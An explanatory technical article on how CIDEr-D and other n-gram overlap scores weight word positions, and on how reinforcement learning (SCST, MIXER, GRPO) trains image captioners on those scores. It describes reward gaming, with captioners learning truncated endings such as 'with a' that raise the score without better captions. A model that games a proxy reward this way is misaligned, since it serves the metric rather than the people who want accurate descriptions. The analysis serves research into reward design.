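# How CIDEr-D and other n-gram rewards favour some positions in a sentence over others

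## Image captions, reference-based scores and training on a score

Image captioning is the task of producing a sentence that describes a picture. Neural networks became the dominant method around 2015, and researchers mostly grade them with a program that compares the network's sentence with several that people wrote about the same picture. One widely used score, CIDEr-D, counts the short word sequences that the generated caption shares with the human ones, gives more weight to rarer sequences, and applies a penalty when the lengths differ. Researchers have also trained networks to maximize the CIDEr-D score of their captions.

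This training produces some broken captions. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, list "a tall building with a clock tower with a", which scored 160.1 despite stopping before its last noun.

Human captions usually score far lower. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected one extra human caption for each image in their test set and scored it as if a machine had written it. The average was 0.854, or 85.4 on the scale that Guo and colleagues use. Comparing one image with an average over thousands is not fair, since a single image can score far above the average. But Guo and colleagues list three more captions of the same kind, including "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" at 146.5. They also show a caption that scores higher when it stops mid-phrase like this than when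 it doesn't, even though the score is based on good human sentences.

### Reference captions and overlap

The human sentences are called reference captions, and most of the work below takes them from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of photographs from Flickr. Chen and colleagues gathered five captions for each picture from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and forty for 5,000 of the test pictures. The instructions told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details, proper names and guesses about the past or future. Rules like these push people towards plain, generic sentences, which are well suited to scoring by word matching.

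People describe the same picture in different words. If a picture contains an elephant, nearly everyone writes "elephant", but Chen and colleagues found that adjectives such as "bright" appear inconsistently. A good caption can therefore fail to match the reference captions.

Overlap scores compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "a clock tower" is a 3-gram. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of a caption's n-grams occur in the references, with a penalty for captions that are too short. ROUGE leans towards measuring how much of the references the caption recovers. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. CIDEr-D uses runs of one to four words and weights each by its rarity. All of these scores depend on how many references there are. On BLEU-4, the version that goes up to 4-grams, the spare human captions got 0.217 against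 five references and 0.471 on the pictures that had forty, because the larger set gave them more wordings to match.

None of these programs checks whether a sentence is complete. Suppose (the example is invented) that one reference for the clock tower picture contains the words "a clock tower with a blue roof". The intact caption "a tall building with a clock tower" already matches "a clock tower". Adding "with a" brings in five new runs that the reference also contains:

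- "tower with"
- "clock tower with"
- "tower with a"
- "a clock tower with"
- "clock tower with a"

The caption gets these matches without naming the roof. If it had continued "with a large window", no run containing "large" or "window" would have matched that reference. The fragment also helps by lengthening the caption from seven words to nine, which takes it past the eight-word minimum that Chen and colleagues set for human writers. Their scoring server strips punctuation, so a full stop can't distinguish a finished sentence from an unfinished one.

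A fragment can earn points in this way. To see why a network would learn to write one, we need to know how captioners produce text.

### Producing a caption one word at a time

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes a design that became standard. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers. A second network uses those numbers to give every word in its vocabulary, typically around 10,000 words, a probability of being the first word of the caption. Once the system has picked a word, it feeds that word back in and gets probabilities for the next one. The vocabulary includes an end token (EOS), which ends the caption when it is picked, so at each step it competes with all the words that could continue the sentence.

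There are three common ways of picking the words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so the same picture can yield different captions. Beam search keeps several partial captions, extends each one, and retains only the most probable few. With a beam size of one, it keeps a single partial caption and is the same as greedy decoding.

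A wider beam finds captions to which the model assigns a higher probability, but these do not always score better. Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, which beat greedy decoding by about 2 BLEU points. When they later compared more sizes by CIDEr, a beam of 3 scored best. With the smaller beam, the share of captions that repeated a training caption fell from 80% to 60%. They concluded that either the model had overfitted or the probability it had learned to maximise did not match human judgement.

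### Cross-entropy training and exposure bias

That probability comes from cross-entropy training, which teaches a model to predict each next word of a human caption. For a caption with words $w_1$ to $w_T$, the end token counting as the last, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{image}).$$

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that the person wrote. The end token has its own term, so the model is trained to stop where people stopped. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, models with only this training produced no truncated endings, but nearly half the captions from one model later trained on CIDEr had them.

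In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) set out to remove two weaknesses of cross-entropy training. One is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words in the human caption. When it generates a caption, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, which may be wrong, and it hasn't been trained to continue after a mistake. Errors can then build up towards the end of the sentence. Researchers still dispute how much damage this does in practice.

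In the same year, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* proposed a milder remedy, which was to feed the model its own words during training, rarely at first and then more often. Vinyals and colleagues gained up to 1.5 BLEU-4 points from it. Ranzato and colleagues objected that the target words still come from the human sentence, whatever the model has just written. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" a second time.

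The other weakness is that the loss scores one word at a time, while researchers judge the finished sentence by BLEU or CIDEr. The usual way of training a network can't use these overlap scores directly, because it adjusts each internal number by following the slope of the result, and overlap scores have no useful slope. A slight change to the network shifts its probabilities but mostly leaves the chosen words the same, so the score stays flat, and when a word does change, the score jumps.

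### Training on the score itself

Reinforcement learning gets around this because it needs only the score, not its gradient. The model samples a caption, and a program scores it. Training then makes the caption's word choices slightly more probable if the score is above a baseline, which is roughly the score the model could have expected, and slightly less probable if it is below. Over many captions, the model comes to favour wording that scores well. The score is computed only when the caption is finished, and in the simplest versions it applies equally to every word, including a closing "with a".

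Earlier researchers had tried to optimise test scores directly, but according to Ranzato and colleagues, their methods either handled only linear models or needed a great many samples. Plain reinforcement learning from a random start also failed, because a model that picks at random from 10,000 words at each step almost never produces a caption of ten or more words that is worth rewarding. Their solution, MIXER, starts from a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy, then applies reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. It gradually extends reinforcement learning back towards the start until it covers the whole sentence. In this first successful method, the ends of sentences were therefore trained on the score first and for the longest time.

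The gains were modest in captioning, where BLEU-4 rose from 27.8 to 29.16. Translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on the same score. The summarisation results matter more for choosing a reward, because they show that a higher ROUGE score does not necessarily mean better summaries. A model that Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE improved on that score but got 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the cross-entropy model it was meant to improve on. Training on BLEU gave 9.32.

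Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, made the approach simpler and more effective. In self-critical sequence training (SCST), the baseline is the score of the model's own greedy caption for the same picture. Their best system took the top CIDEr result on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7, though that comparison mixes the training method with other differences between systems. A cleaner one holds the network fixed and varies the training target. With cross-entropy training alone, that network got 90.9 on CIDEr, 28.6 on BLEU-4, 52.3 on ROUGE-L and 24.1 on METEOR. Further training on each score changed those results by this many points:

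| Training target | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each score rose most in the model trained on it. Training on METEOR left the other three scores lower than they were without reinforcement learning. Training on any of the other three targets raised all four scores. CIDEr raised them most overall, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it. They write "CIDEr", as many captioning papers do, but specify that they optimised CIDEr-D. The table is a good argument for choosing CIDEr-D over the other three as a target, but weaker evidence that the captions improved, because all four scores measure overlap with the same references.

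### The score as a proxy

A score used this way is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the quality people want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it; *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) attributes it to Goodhart's work of 1975. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but the two diverge later, when the model reaches unusual outputs that the proxy scores wrongly.

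In captioning, automatic scores already disagreed with human judgment before reinforcement learning widened the gap. COCO's organisers held a public contest in 2015 and entered human captions alongside the machines'. Vinyals and colleagues report that the humans came sixth by CIDEr, computed against forty references, and thirteenth out of sixteen by BLEU-4. Yet human judges rated 63.8% of the human captions as equal to or better than another person's caption, compared with 27.3% of the best machine's captions.

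### Where n-gram rewards remain in use

Captioning researchers trained models on n-gram overlap mainly before 2025, but the scores have stayed in use longer for evaluation. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 314 papers and found that BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE (which compares objects and relations instead of n-grams) had dominated since 2015. The share of word-matching scores is now falling, and in the survey's tests these five agreed with human ratings less well than newer scores did.

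Newer rewards tend to check content. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a video caption into separate claims and has a large vision-language model verify them, which takes a lot of computing. N-gram scores take much less, which is partly why they are still used. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the whole reward for teaching language models to follow general instructions. One 7-billion-parameter model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a learned reward model. The researchers knew that earlier attempts with n-gram rewards had led to unstable training and degraded text.

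Some work on medical reports also still uses n-gram rewards. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) adds BLEU-2 to a measure of diagnostic accuracy, and *Astra* (2026), a system that writes reports on CT scans, was tested with an average of BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR alongside three clinical rewards.

Captioning papers also still use the older method. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) trains on COCO with cross-entropy first and then with CIDEr-D as the reward. In the smaller field of describing what has changed between two satellite images, *HIMEC* (2026) applies SCST as a second training stage. *MGRL-RSCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does too, with a reward that combines BLEU and CIDEr with checks on whether the caption reports the right changes. It deletes the end token before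 computing the two n-gram scores. Rennie and colleagues had warned about that step a decade earlier, because when they left the end token out of the CIDEr-D calculation, fragments such as "with a" dominated the gains in score.

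## Calculating how CIDEr-D weights each word of a caption

Deleting one token can change which captions score well because CIDEr-D adds up matches between short runs of words, and each word belongs to several runs. The formula has no term for a word's position in the sentence, but position still affects the score, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

### From shared n-grams to a score

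Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about a picture. They kept this separate from how much people like the caption, because judges often prefer a sentence that isn't typical. In the same paper, they proposed CIDEr-D, a modified version of the score.

The calculation splits each caption into its n-grams of one, two, three and four words. Every n-gram $k$ in a caption $s$ then gets a weight:

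$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \, \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, $|I|$ is the number of images in the collection, and $d_k$ is the number of images with the n-gram in at least one reference caption. The fraction in front is the n-gram's share of all the n-grams in the caption. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (idf) weight, which is larger when fewer images have the n-gram in their references.

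The usual COCO training set has 113,287 images. An n-gram that occurs in the references of every image has an idf weight of log 1, which is zero. The weight rises to 2.3 for an n-gram that occurs in the references of 10% of the images, 4.6 for 1%, and 11.6 for a single image.

For each length $n$, the scorer treats the weights of a caption as a vector with one coordinate for every possible n-gram of that length. It then computes the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and a reference's vector. To do this, it multiplies the two weights of each shared n-gram, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the caption and reference share no n-grams of that length. An n-gram that appears in only the caption or only the reference makes that text's vector longer, which lowers the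 similarity.

CIDEr averages these similarities over the references and then over the four lengths. CIDEr-D puts two more elements into the formula. For a caption $c$ with $m$ references $s_1$ to $s_m$, the part for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \; \frac{\min\!\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

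where $l$ is the number of words and $\sigma = 6$. The final score is the plain average of the four parts, so single words together count for a quarter of the score, and so do four-word runs.

Vedantam and colleagues added the factor of 10 only so that typical scores would look like those of other metrics. The highest possible score is therefore 10, which captioning papers would generally report as 1000 because they multiply scores by 100. The human average of 85.4 that Chen and colleagues measured is less than a tenth of that maximum. Scores are this low because no caption can match five differently worded references at once. An exact copy of one reference gets 2 points from it (a fifth of 10), plus credit for any n-grams it shares with the other four.

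### The defences against gaming

Captioning researchers use "gaming" to mean getting a high score for a sentence that people would judge to be poor. Vedantam and colleagues expected this to happen once somebody optimised for CIDEr, so they made three changes to the metric in advance. According to the notes Vedantam published with the code, the D in CIDEr-D stands for "Defended".

CIDEr reduces words to their stems before matching, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all count as "fish". CIDEr-D doesn't, so a caption has to use the same form of a word as the reference caption to get a match.

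The exponential in the formula penalizes differences in length, because CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words likely to match. With $\sigma = 6$, a caption keeps 99% of its similarity to a reference if their lengths differ by one word, 95% if they differ by two, and 61% if they differ by six. *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) reports that COCO captions average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2, so most length differences there lower the score only slightly. The same fixed $\sigma$ works badly on collections with much longer references.

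A model could get around a length penalty by repeating a good word until the caption is long enough, so Vedantam and colleagues also added clipping, the $\min$ in the formula. Suppose the reference is "a dog sleeps" and all three words have the same idf weight. Without clipping, the caption "dog dog dog" has a single-word similarity of 0.58, the same as the caption "dog". Clipping counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This cuts the numerator to a third, but the denominator still counts all three occurrences of "dog", so the similarity falls to 0.19.

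*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced clipping with the example of a candidate translation that consisted of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in a reference, but no reference contains "the" more than twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

These changes deal with word forms, length and repetition, but not with captions that are about the right length, repeat nothing and stop in the middle of a phrase.

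### The paper's formula and the code

The reward used in training is the output of the released CIDEr-D program, which differs from the published formula in ways that matter for this calculation. RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, contains an adapted copy of the program that still has the original programmer's comments on the clipping and the length penalty.

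The code uses raw counts, whereas the paper's formula uses each n-gram's share of the caption. This makes no difference for plain CIDEr, because a cosine ignores the scale of a vector, but it matters with clipping. Suppose a caption consists of the first five words of a ten-word reference. Each word is a fifth of the caption but only a tenth of the reference, so the published formula, read literally, would clip every word, and the similarity on single words would drop from 0.71 to 0.35. The length penalty would then lower it again. Shares would also allow some repetition, because in a caption twice as long as the reference, a word could occur twice as often as it does in the reference without being clipped. Raw counts avoid both problems, and Vedantam and colleagues say in their text that they clip the number of occurrences. With raw counts, a caption that stops early loses less than the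 published formula suggests.

The other difference concerns n-grams that occur in no reference for any image. For these, $d_k$ is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The code sets $d_k$ to 1 instead, which gives these n-grams the largest possible idf weight. They can't match any reference, so they only lengthen the caption's vector and lower its score. If a picture shows a heron but the word "heron" occurs nowhere in the reference collection, a model that writes "heron" loses more of its score than one that writes a common but wrong word.

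An n-gram's rarity depends on the collection of references. By default, the released code computes the idf weights from the references it is given, so with a single image every weight is log 1 and every score is zero. Vedantam recommends using stored weights from the COCO validation set when there are only a few images. Training programs that score captions in small batches have the same problem, so the captioning library X-modaler loads its document frequencies from a file (*Source code for xmodaler.scorer.cider*). Two projects that both report training on CIDEr-D can therefore be using different weights.

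### Agreement with human judgments

Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr by showing people three sentences and no picture. Sentence A was a reference caption, and people chose whether B or C was more similar to it. The researchers repeated this with many references for the same picture to find a winner for each pair of captions, then counted how often CIDEr gave the winner the higher score.

With 48 references per picture, it did so for 84% of the pairs, both on photographs and on clip-art scenes. With five references, then the usual number, simple versions of BLEU and ROUGE reached 76% and 74% on the photographs. To compare CIDEr with people, the researchers used half the references to determine the winners and the other half to predict them. People predicted 90% of the winners on the photographs and 83% on the clip art, while CIDEr predicted 82% on both. The idf weights contributed a good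 deal to CIDEr's accuracy, which fell significantly when the researchers made all the weights equal.

CIDEr was much more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones. On the photographs, it was right 99.7% of the time when one of two human captions described a different picture, and 92.1% of the time when a human caption was compared with a machine's. When both captions came from machines, it was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.7% for METEOR, 63.6% for BLEU-4 and 50% for chance. The result for two machine captions matters most for a reward, because self-critical training compares two captions from the same model. Those captions will usually differ less than the ones in this test, which came from different systems.

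All of these figures are for CIDEr, not CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues report that the two rank sentences very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and dos Santos and colleagues later ran CIDEr-D on the same photographs and found it about as accurate as their own variant. But the machine captions in the original test came from systems that had not been trained on CIDEr. Training on a metric pushes a model towards sentences that score well, and good agreement on ordinary sentences is weak evidence about those.

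### Matching ignores position

Papineni and colleagues describe BLEU's matches as "position-independent", and CIDEr-D's are too. The scorer breaks a caption into a bag of n-grams without recording where each one appeared, so a phrase from the start of the reference still counts as a match if it appears at the end of the caption.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn worked out how much freedom this gives in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. In a machine translation of 18 tokens, including punctuation, they found seven places where two neighbouring tokens formed a pair that no reference contained. Cutting the sentence at these places gives eight blocks, among them "Appeared calm", "he was" and "to the American plane". No matching n-gram can cross a cut, because it would contain an unmatched pair, so the blocks can go in any order without losing a match. One reordering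 with the same BLEU score begins "which will he was, when taken".

A sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k-b$ blocks, so at least $(k-b)!$ orderings score no worse. In the example this is 8!, or 40,320. For some translations in a 2005 evaluation, the number was above $10^{73}$. A sentence closer to a reference has fewer such orderings, and an exact copy is a single block, so it can't be reordered this way.

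CIDEr-D has nearly the same weakness. Reordering the blocks preserves every match and the caption's length, so the numerator can't fall. The norm of the caption's vector can change, though, because new n-grams appear where the blocks meet. If the old joins were phrases that occur elsewhere in the collection and the new ones occur nowhere in it, the new ones get the largest idf weight, which increases the norm and lowers the score somewhat. CIDEr-D therefore slightly favours familiar joins between words, unlike BLEU.

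CIDEr-D also differs from BLEU in how it weights individual words. Callison-Burch and colleagues objected that BLEU weights all words equally, so omitting an important noun lowers a translation's score no more than omitting "the". CIDEr-D's idf weights largely remove this problem.

### What a word is worth at each position

Position affects a word's weight indirectly, through the number of n-grams that contain the word. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, ten in total. The first word belongs to only one of each length, four in total, because no word precedes it. The second word belongs to seven and the third to nine. The counts are the same going inwards from the last word. A sentence needs at least seven words for any word to belong to ten n-grams, and in a ten-word caption only words four to seven do.

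An invented example can turn these counts into points. It uses one reference of ten words, close to the COCO average, in which no n-gram occurs twice. Every n-gram has the same idf weight, including any that a wrong word creates. The results are calculated from the formula and are not a published finding.

The reference has ten 1-grams, nine 2-grams, eight 3-grams and seven 4-grams. Each length is worth 2.5 points in total, so a matching 1-gram adds 0.25 points, a 2-gram 0.28, a 3-gram 0.31 and a 4-gram 0.36. A perfect copy matches all 34 n-grams and scores 10.

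Replacing the first or last word with a wrong one removes one match of each length and lowers the score by about 1.2 points, to 8.8. Replacing a middle word lowers it by 3.2 points, to 6.8: 0.25 for the word itself, 0.56 for two pairs, 0.94 for three runs of three and 1.43 for four runs of four. A wrong word in the middle therefore lowers the score by more than two and a half times as much as one at either end. The word itself is worth 0.25 points in any position, so the whole difference comes from the pairs and longer runs.

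The result changes if the scorer counts the end token. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, describe including it as the standard practice when CIDEr-D is the reward. Captions sent to the COCO server for evaluation are plain text without this token, so in the standard setup the training reward differs slightly from the score in the results table.

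With the end token, the ten-word caption has eleven units, so the last word is no longer at the edge and belongs to seven n-grams instead of four. The word before it goes from seven to nine, and the one before that from nine to ten.

| Wrong word | n-grams containing it, no end token | Score, no end token | n-grams containing it, with end token | Score, with end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 8.8 | 4 | 8.9 |
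| 2nd | 7 | 7.9 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 9 | 7.2 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4th to 7th | 10 | 6.8 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 8th | 9 | 7.2 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 9th | 7 | 7.9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10th | 4 | 8.8 | 7 | 8.1 |

A wrong last word now lowers the score by 1.9 points, and a wrong first word lowers it by 1.1. The calculation includes no symbol for the start of the caption, so the change adds weight only to the ending.

Equal weights are a doubtful assumption for the end token. Hu and colleagues explain the token's usefulness by saying that it has a higher weight than function words such as "a" and "with". Under the formula, this can't be true of the token alone, because if every reference ends with it, it occurs with every image and its idf weight is zero. The weight must come from the longer n-grams that contain it, such as "tower" followed by the end token. Setting the token's own weight to zero barely changes the example.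 A caption with a wrong last word still scores 8.1, and one with a wrong middle word scores 7.2.

Leaving out the last word lowers the score less than getting it wrong, because a missing word adds no unmatched n-grams to the caption.

### Why the effect is smaller in real captions

In the example, everything else in the caption matches the reference, but real captions rarely match so closely. If both the fourth and the seventh word are wrong, no run of four words matches any longer and the score is 4.0. The fifth word is now between two errors, and only the sixth word beside it matches, so it belongs to two matching n-grams and is worth 0.53 points. The first word is still followed by two matching words, so it belongs to three matching n-grams and is worth 0.84. Getting the middle word wrong therefore now lowers the score less than getting the first word wrong.

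So words in the middle of a long matching stretch have the advantage, and a stretch ends at a word that doesn't match or at the edge of the sentence. In a caption that shares only scattered single words with its references, position makes no difference. The low scores of human captions suggest that long matching stretches are uncommon even when people write both the caption and the references, though training on CIDEr-D encourages a model to produce more of them.

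Using several references reduces the effect further. If a caption closely resembles one of its five references and shares nothing with the other four, every loss in the table shrinks to a fifth. On the scale that papers use, a wrong middle word then lowers the score by 63 points, and a wrong word at either end lowers it by 24. Both losses are still large compared with the human average of 85.4.

### Rare words against edge words

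The idf weights can easily outweigh all of this. When an n-gram matches, the formula multiplies its weight in the caption by its weight in the reference, so the idf weight is squared. A word that occurs with 1% of the images has twice the idf weight of one that occurs with 10%, so a match on it adds four times as much to the numerator. "A" occurs with nearly every image. If it occurred with 95% of them, its idf weight would be 0.05, and a match on that word alone would add almost nothing at any position.

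In *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed such weights for the words and phrases in COCO to pick out the informative ones. They treat "a" and "on" as common words that almost every sentence needs, and give "doing tricks on the ramp" as an example of a detailed, less frequent phrase.

Suppose the ten-word reference without an end token ends in a rare noun, and every n-gram containing that noun has twice the weight of the others. If the wrong word is as rare as the one it replaces, a wrong last word lowers the score to 6.5, while a wrong word in the middle lowers it to 7.7. Doubling the last word's weight therefore reverses which error lowers the score more. In practice, the doubling won't be so uniform, because a common word can be part of a rare phrase. The edge effect comes from long matches, and the weight of a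 four-word match depends on how often people write all four words together.

In English captions the rare words tend to come late. Vedantam and colleagues print 48 human captions of one photograph, a man fishing from a canoe. Three quarters of them begin with "a man" or "a person". All but four end with a noun, and in half of them that noun is "lake". In any collection of everyday photographs, "a man" must occur in the captions of far more images than "lake" does. One photograph is weak evidence, but the pattern is familiar from the captions in most papers. CIDEr-D will therefore often give more credit for the last word than for the first.

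Wrong words have idf weights too, and a very rare one lowers the score more. Suppose that each n-gram in the reference occurs with about 340 of COCO's 113,287 training images, which gives it half the largest possible weight, and that the wrong word creates only n-grams that occur in no reference. In the equal-weight example, the score is then 5.2 instead of 6.8 with a wrong middle word, and 7.6 instead of 8.8 with a wrong word at either end. An error still lowers the score more in the middle. So does a correct word that no reference uses, so a model loses the least reward by trying unusual wording at the edges.

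If the model responded only to these differences in reward, the edge effect might produce more variety at both ends of a caption, but it wouldn't produce a weakness at the end in particular. Without an end token, the first and last words belong to equally many n-grams, as do the second and second-to-last. Adding the end token makes words near the end affect the score more, and the usual placement of nouns adds to this. So if models trained on CIDEr-D make mistakes mainly at the ends of captions, the edge effect can't be the whole reason. Another cause must affect the two ends differently, and an obvious candidate is that the model writes from left to right and can stop at any point.

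## Tracing how one sentence score becomes a signal for each word

Whether the order of writing matters depends on how training uses the caption's score to assign credit to each word. Self-critical sequence training (SCST) gives every word in the caption the same credit.

### One step of self-critical training

For each picture, SCST samples one caption and decodes another greedily. The sample's score minus the greedy score is the advantage. Training then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

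$$\big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s_t \mid w^s_1,\ldots,w^s_{t-1},\text{image})$$

where $w^s$ is the sampled caption, $\hat w$ the greedy one and $r$ the score. Each term in the sum is the change that would make one sampled word more probable after the words before it. The advantage in front has no index $t$, so it multiplies every term equally.

Words still move by different amounts, depending on how probable they were. The network computes probabilities from a raw score for each word in the vocabulary, called a logit. In Rennie and colleagues' formula, an advantage $A$ pushes up the logit of a sampled word with probability $p$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$, so a word the model was already sure of hardly moves. The advantage pushes down the logit of every other word in proportion to $A$ times that word's own probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*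 (2026) derives the same expression for language models.

The ten-word reference from the earlier calculation, with equal weights and the end token counted, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the greedy caption has a wrong fifth word and scores 7.2. The sampled caption gets the fifth word right but ends in the wrong noun, and scores 8.1. The advantage is 0.9. With some invented probabilities, the pushes are:

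| Word in the sampled caption | Matches the reference | Probability | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | yes | 0.95 | +0.045 |
| 5th | yes | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| 10th | no | 0.10 | +0.81 |

The good opening and the poor ending both become more probable, and the wrong noun's logit rises 18 times as much as the first word's. If the right noun had a probability of 0.7 at that point, its logit falls by 0.63. Conversely, if the greedy caption ends in the wrong noun, and a sample corrects the noun but gets the fifth word wrong, the advantage is −0.9 and the corrected noun becomes less probable.

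The end token gets credit like any other word. Rennie and colleagues attach the reward to the first end token in the sample, because otherwise nothing trains the model to end its sentences, and they run on.

Despite this crude credit, SCST works well when judged by CIDEr, the score it trains on. One attention model, which looks at different parts of the picture for different words, went from 99.0 to 111.3 with greedy decoding. SCST's 114.7 on the COCO server came from four models combined.

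### What many samples add up to

The errors in single steps tend to cancel because samples with the right noun score higher on average than samples with the wrong one.

To put this exactly, fix the words before position $t$. Let $Q(v)$ be the average final score if the model picks word $v$ there and samples the rest of the caption, and let $V$ be the average of $Q$ over all the words it might pick, weighted by their probabilities. The expected push on the logit of $v$ is then

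$$p(v)\,\big(Q(v)-V\big).$$

The greedy score drops out of the expression because, as Rennie and colleagues prove, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled words. Random variation elsewhere in the sentence averages out too. A word therefore gains probability if captions that use it at that point score better, on average, than captions that use the alternatives.

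If all the plausible words lead to about the same score, the expected update for each is close to zero. The noise doesn't shrink similarly, because each sample's advantage still depends on the whole caption.

Suppose two words are equally likely at some position, and the rest of the caption makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 40 points on the scale papers use. A reasonable test for telling the words apart requires the difference between their average scores to be twice its standard error. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the test takes 64 samples if the choice of word changes the score by 20 points and 1,024 if it changes the score by 5.

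In the ten-word example with the end token, a wrong word lowers the score by 2.8 points in the middle, 1.9 at the end and 1.1 at the start. If the noise were equal at every position, learning the last word would take about twice as many samples as learning a middle one, and learning the first word more than six times as many. A captioner doesn't need that many samples of each picture, since what it learns from one picture carries over to similar ones. But positions where a wrong word lowers the score less still get a weaker signal under the same noise, so chance has more influence on which words the model comes to prefer there.

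### Early words shape the later ones

Those score reductions apply only if the other words stay the same when one word changes. In a model that writes from left to right, changing one word often changes the words after it. If a caption starts with "two" instead of "a", the model has to continue with a plural noun and probably a different verb and object. $Q(v)$ includes the effect of these later changes, so the first word affects the score through far more than the few n-grams that contain it. Only the end token follows the last word, so that word affects the score only through its own n-grams.

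Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, measured this kind of influence in language models that solve mathematics problems. They replaced a token (a word or part of a word) that the model was uncertain about with the model's most probable alternative, then generated 32 continuations from each version. Replacing early tokens changed the share of correct answers considerably, while replacing late ones changed it very little, although the model was about as uncertain at the end of an answer as at the beginning.

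The answers in that experiment were about a thousand tokens long, and the reward depended only on whether the solution was correct. A caption has about ten words and is scored on its wording, so late words should matter more than they did there. Still, the experiment supports treating the start and end of a caption differently, even when the first and last words belong to the same number of n-grams.

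### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is used to reduce noise and doesn't change the expected signal. SCST is a version of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that can also run with no baseline or with one that a network learns to predict. Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioner with each option from four random starting points. Its average CIDEr score was 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy score as the baseline.

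During the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, and the gradients were noisier than with a learned baseline. Because most advantages are negative at this stage, training begins by making sampled words less probable.

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, samples five captions per picture and compares each one's score with the average of the other four. This needs no greedy caption and gave less noisy gradients throughout. CIDEr rose on all four models tested, including from 122.7 to 123.9 on the widely used Up-Down model and from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer. With longer training and five random starts, the gain on Up-Down was smaller, from 127.3 to 127.9. The averaging matters, because using only one other sample as the baseline gave 122.1, slightly worse than using the greedy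 caption.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed for language models, uses a similar baseline. It subtracts the average reward of a group of samples and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also limits how far each update can move the model and penalises distance from a reference model. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, tried it on a small captioner with CIDEr as the reward. Cross-entropy training scored 84.3, SCST 97.6 and GRPO 100.0. GRPO used five samples per picture while SCST used one, and Liang did not test Luo's baseline, so the gain could come from the larger group alone. Liang expects GRPO to make captions more diverse, but reports no measure of diversity.

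Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in score the same weight as a large one. Suppose four of five captions score 100 and the fifth scores 102. The fifth gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5. If the fifth had scored 160, the advantages would be the same. When the five captions differ only in a final word that hardly matters, GRPO therefore trains on that word as strongly as it would on a serious error.

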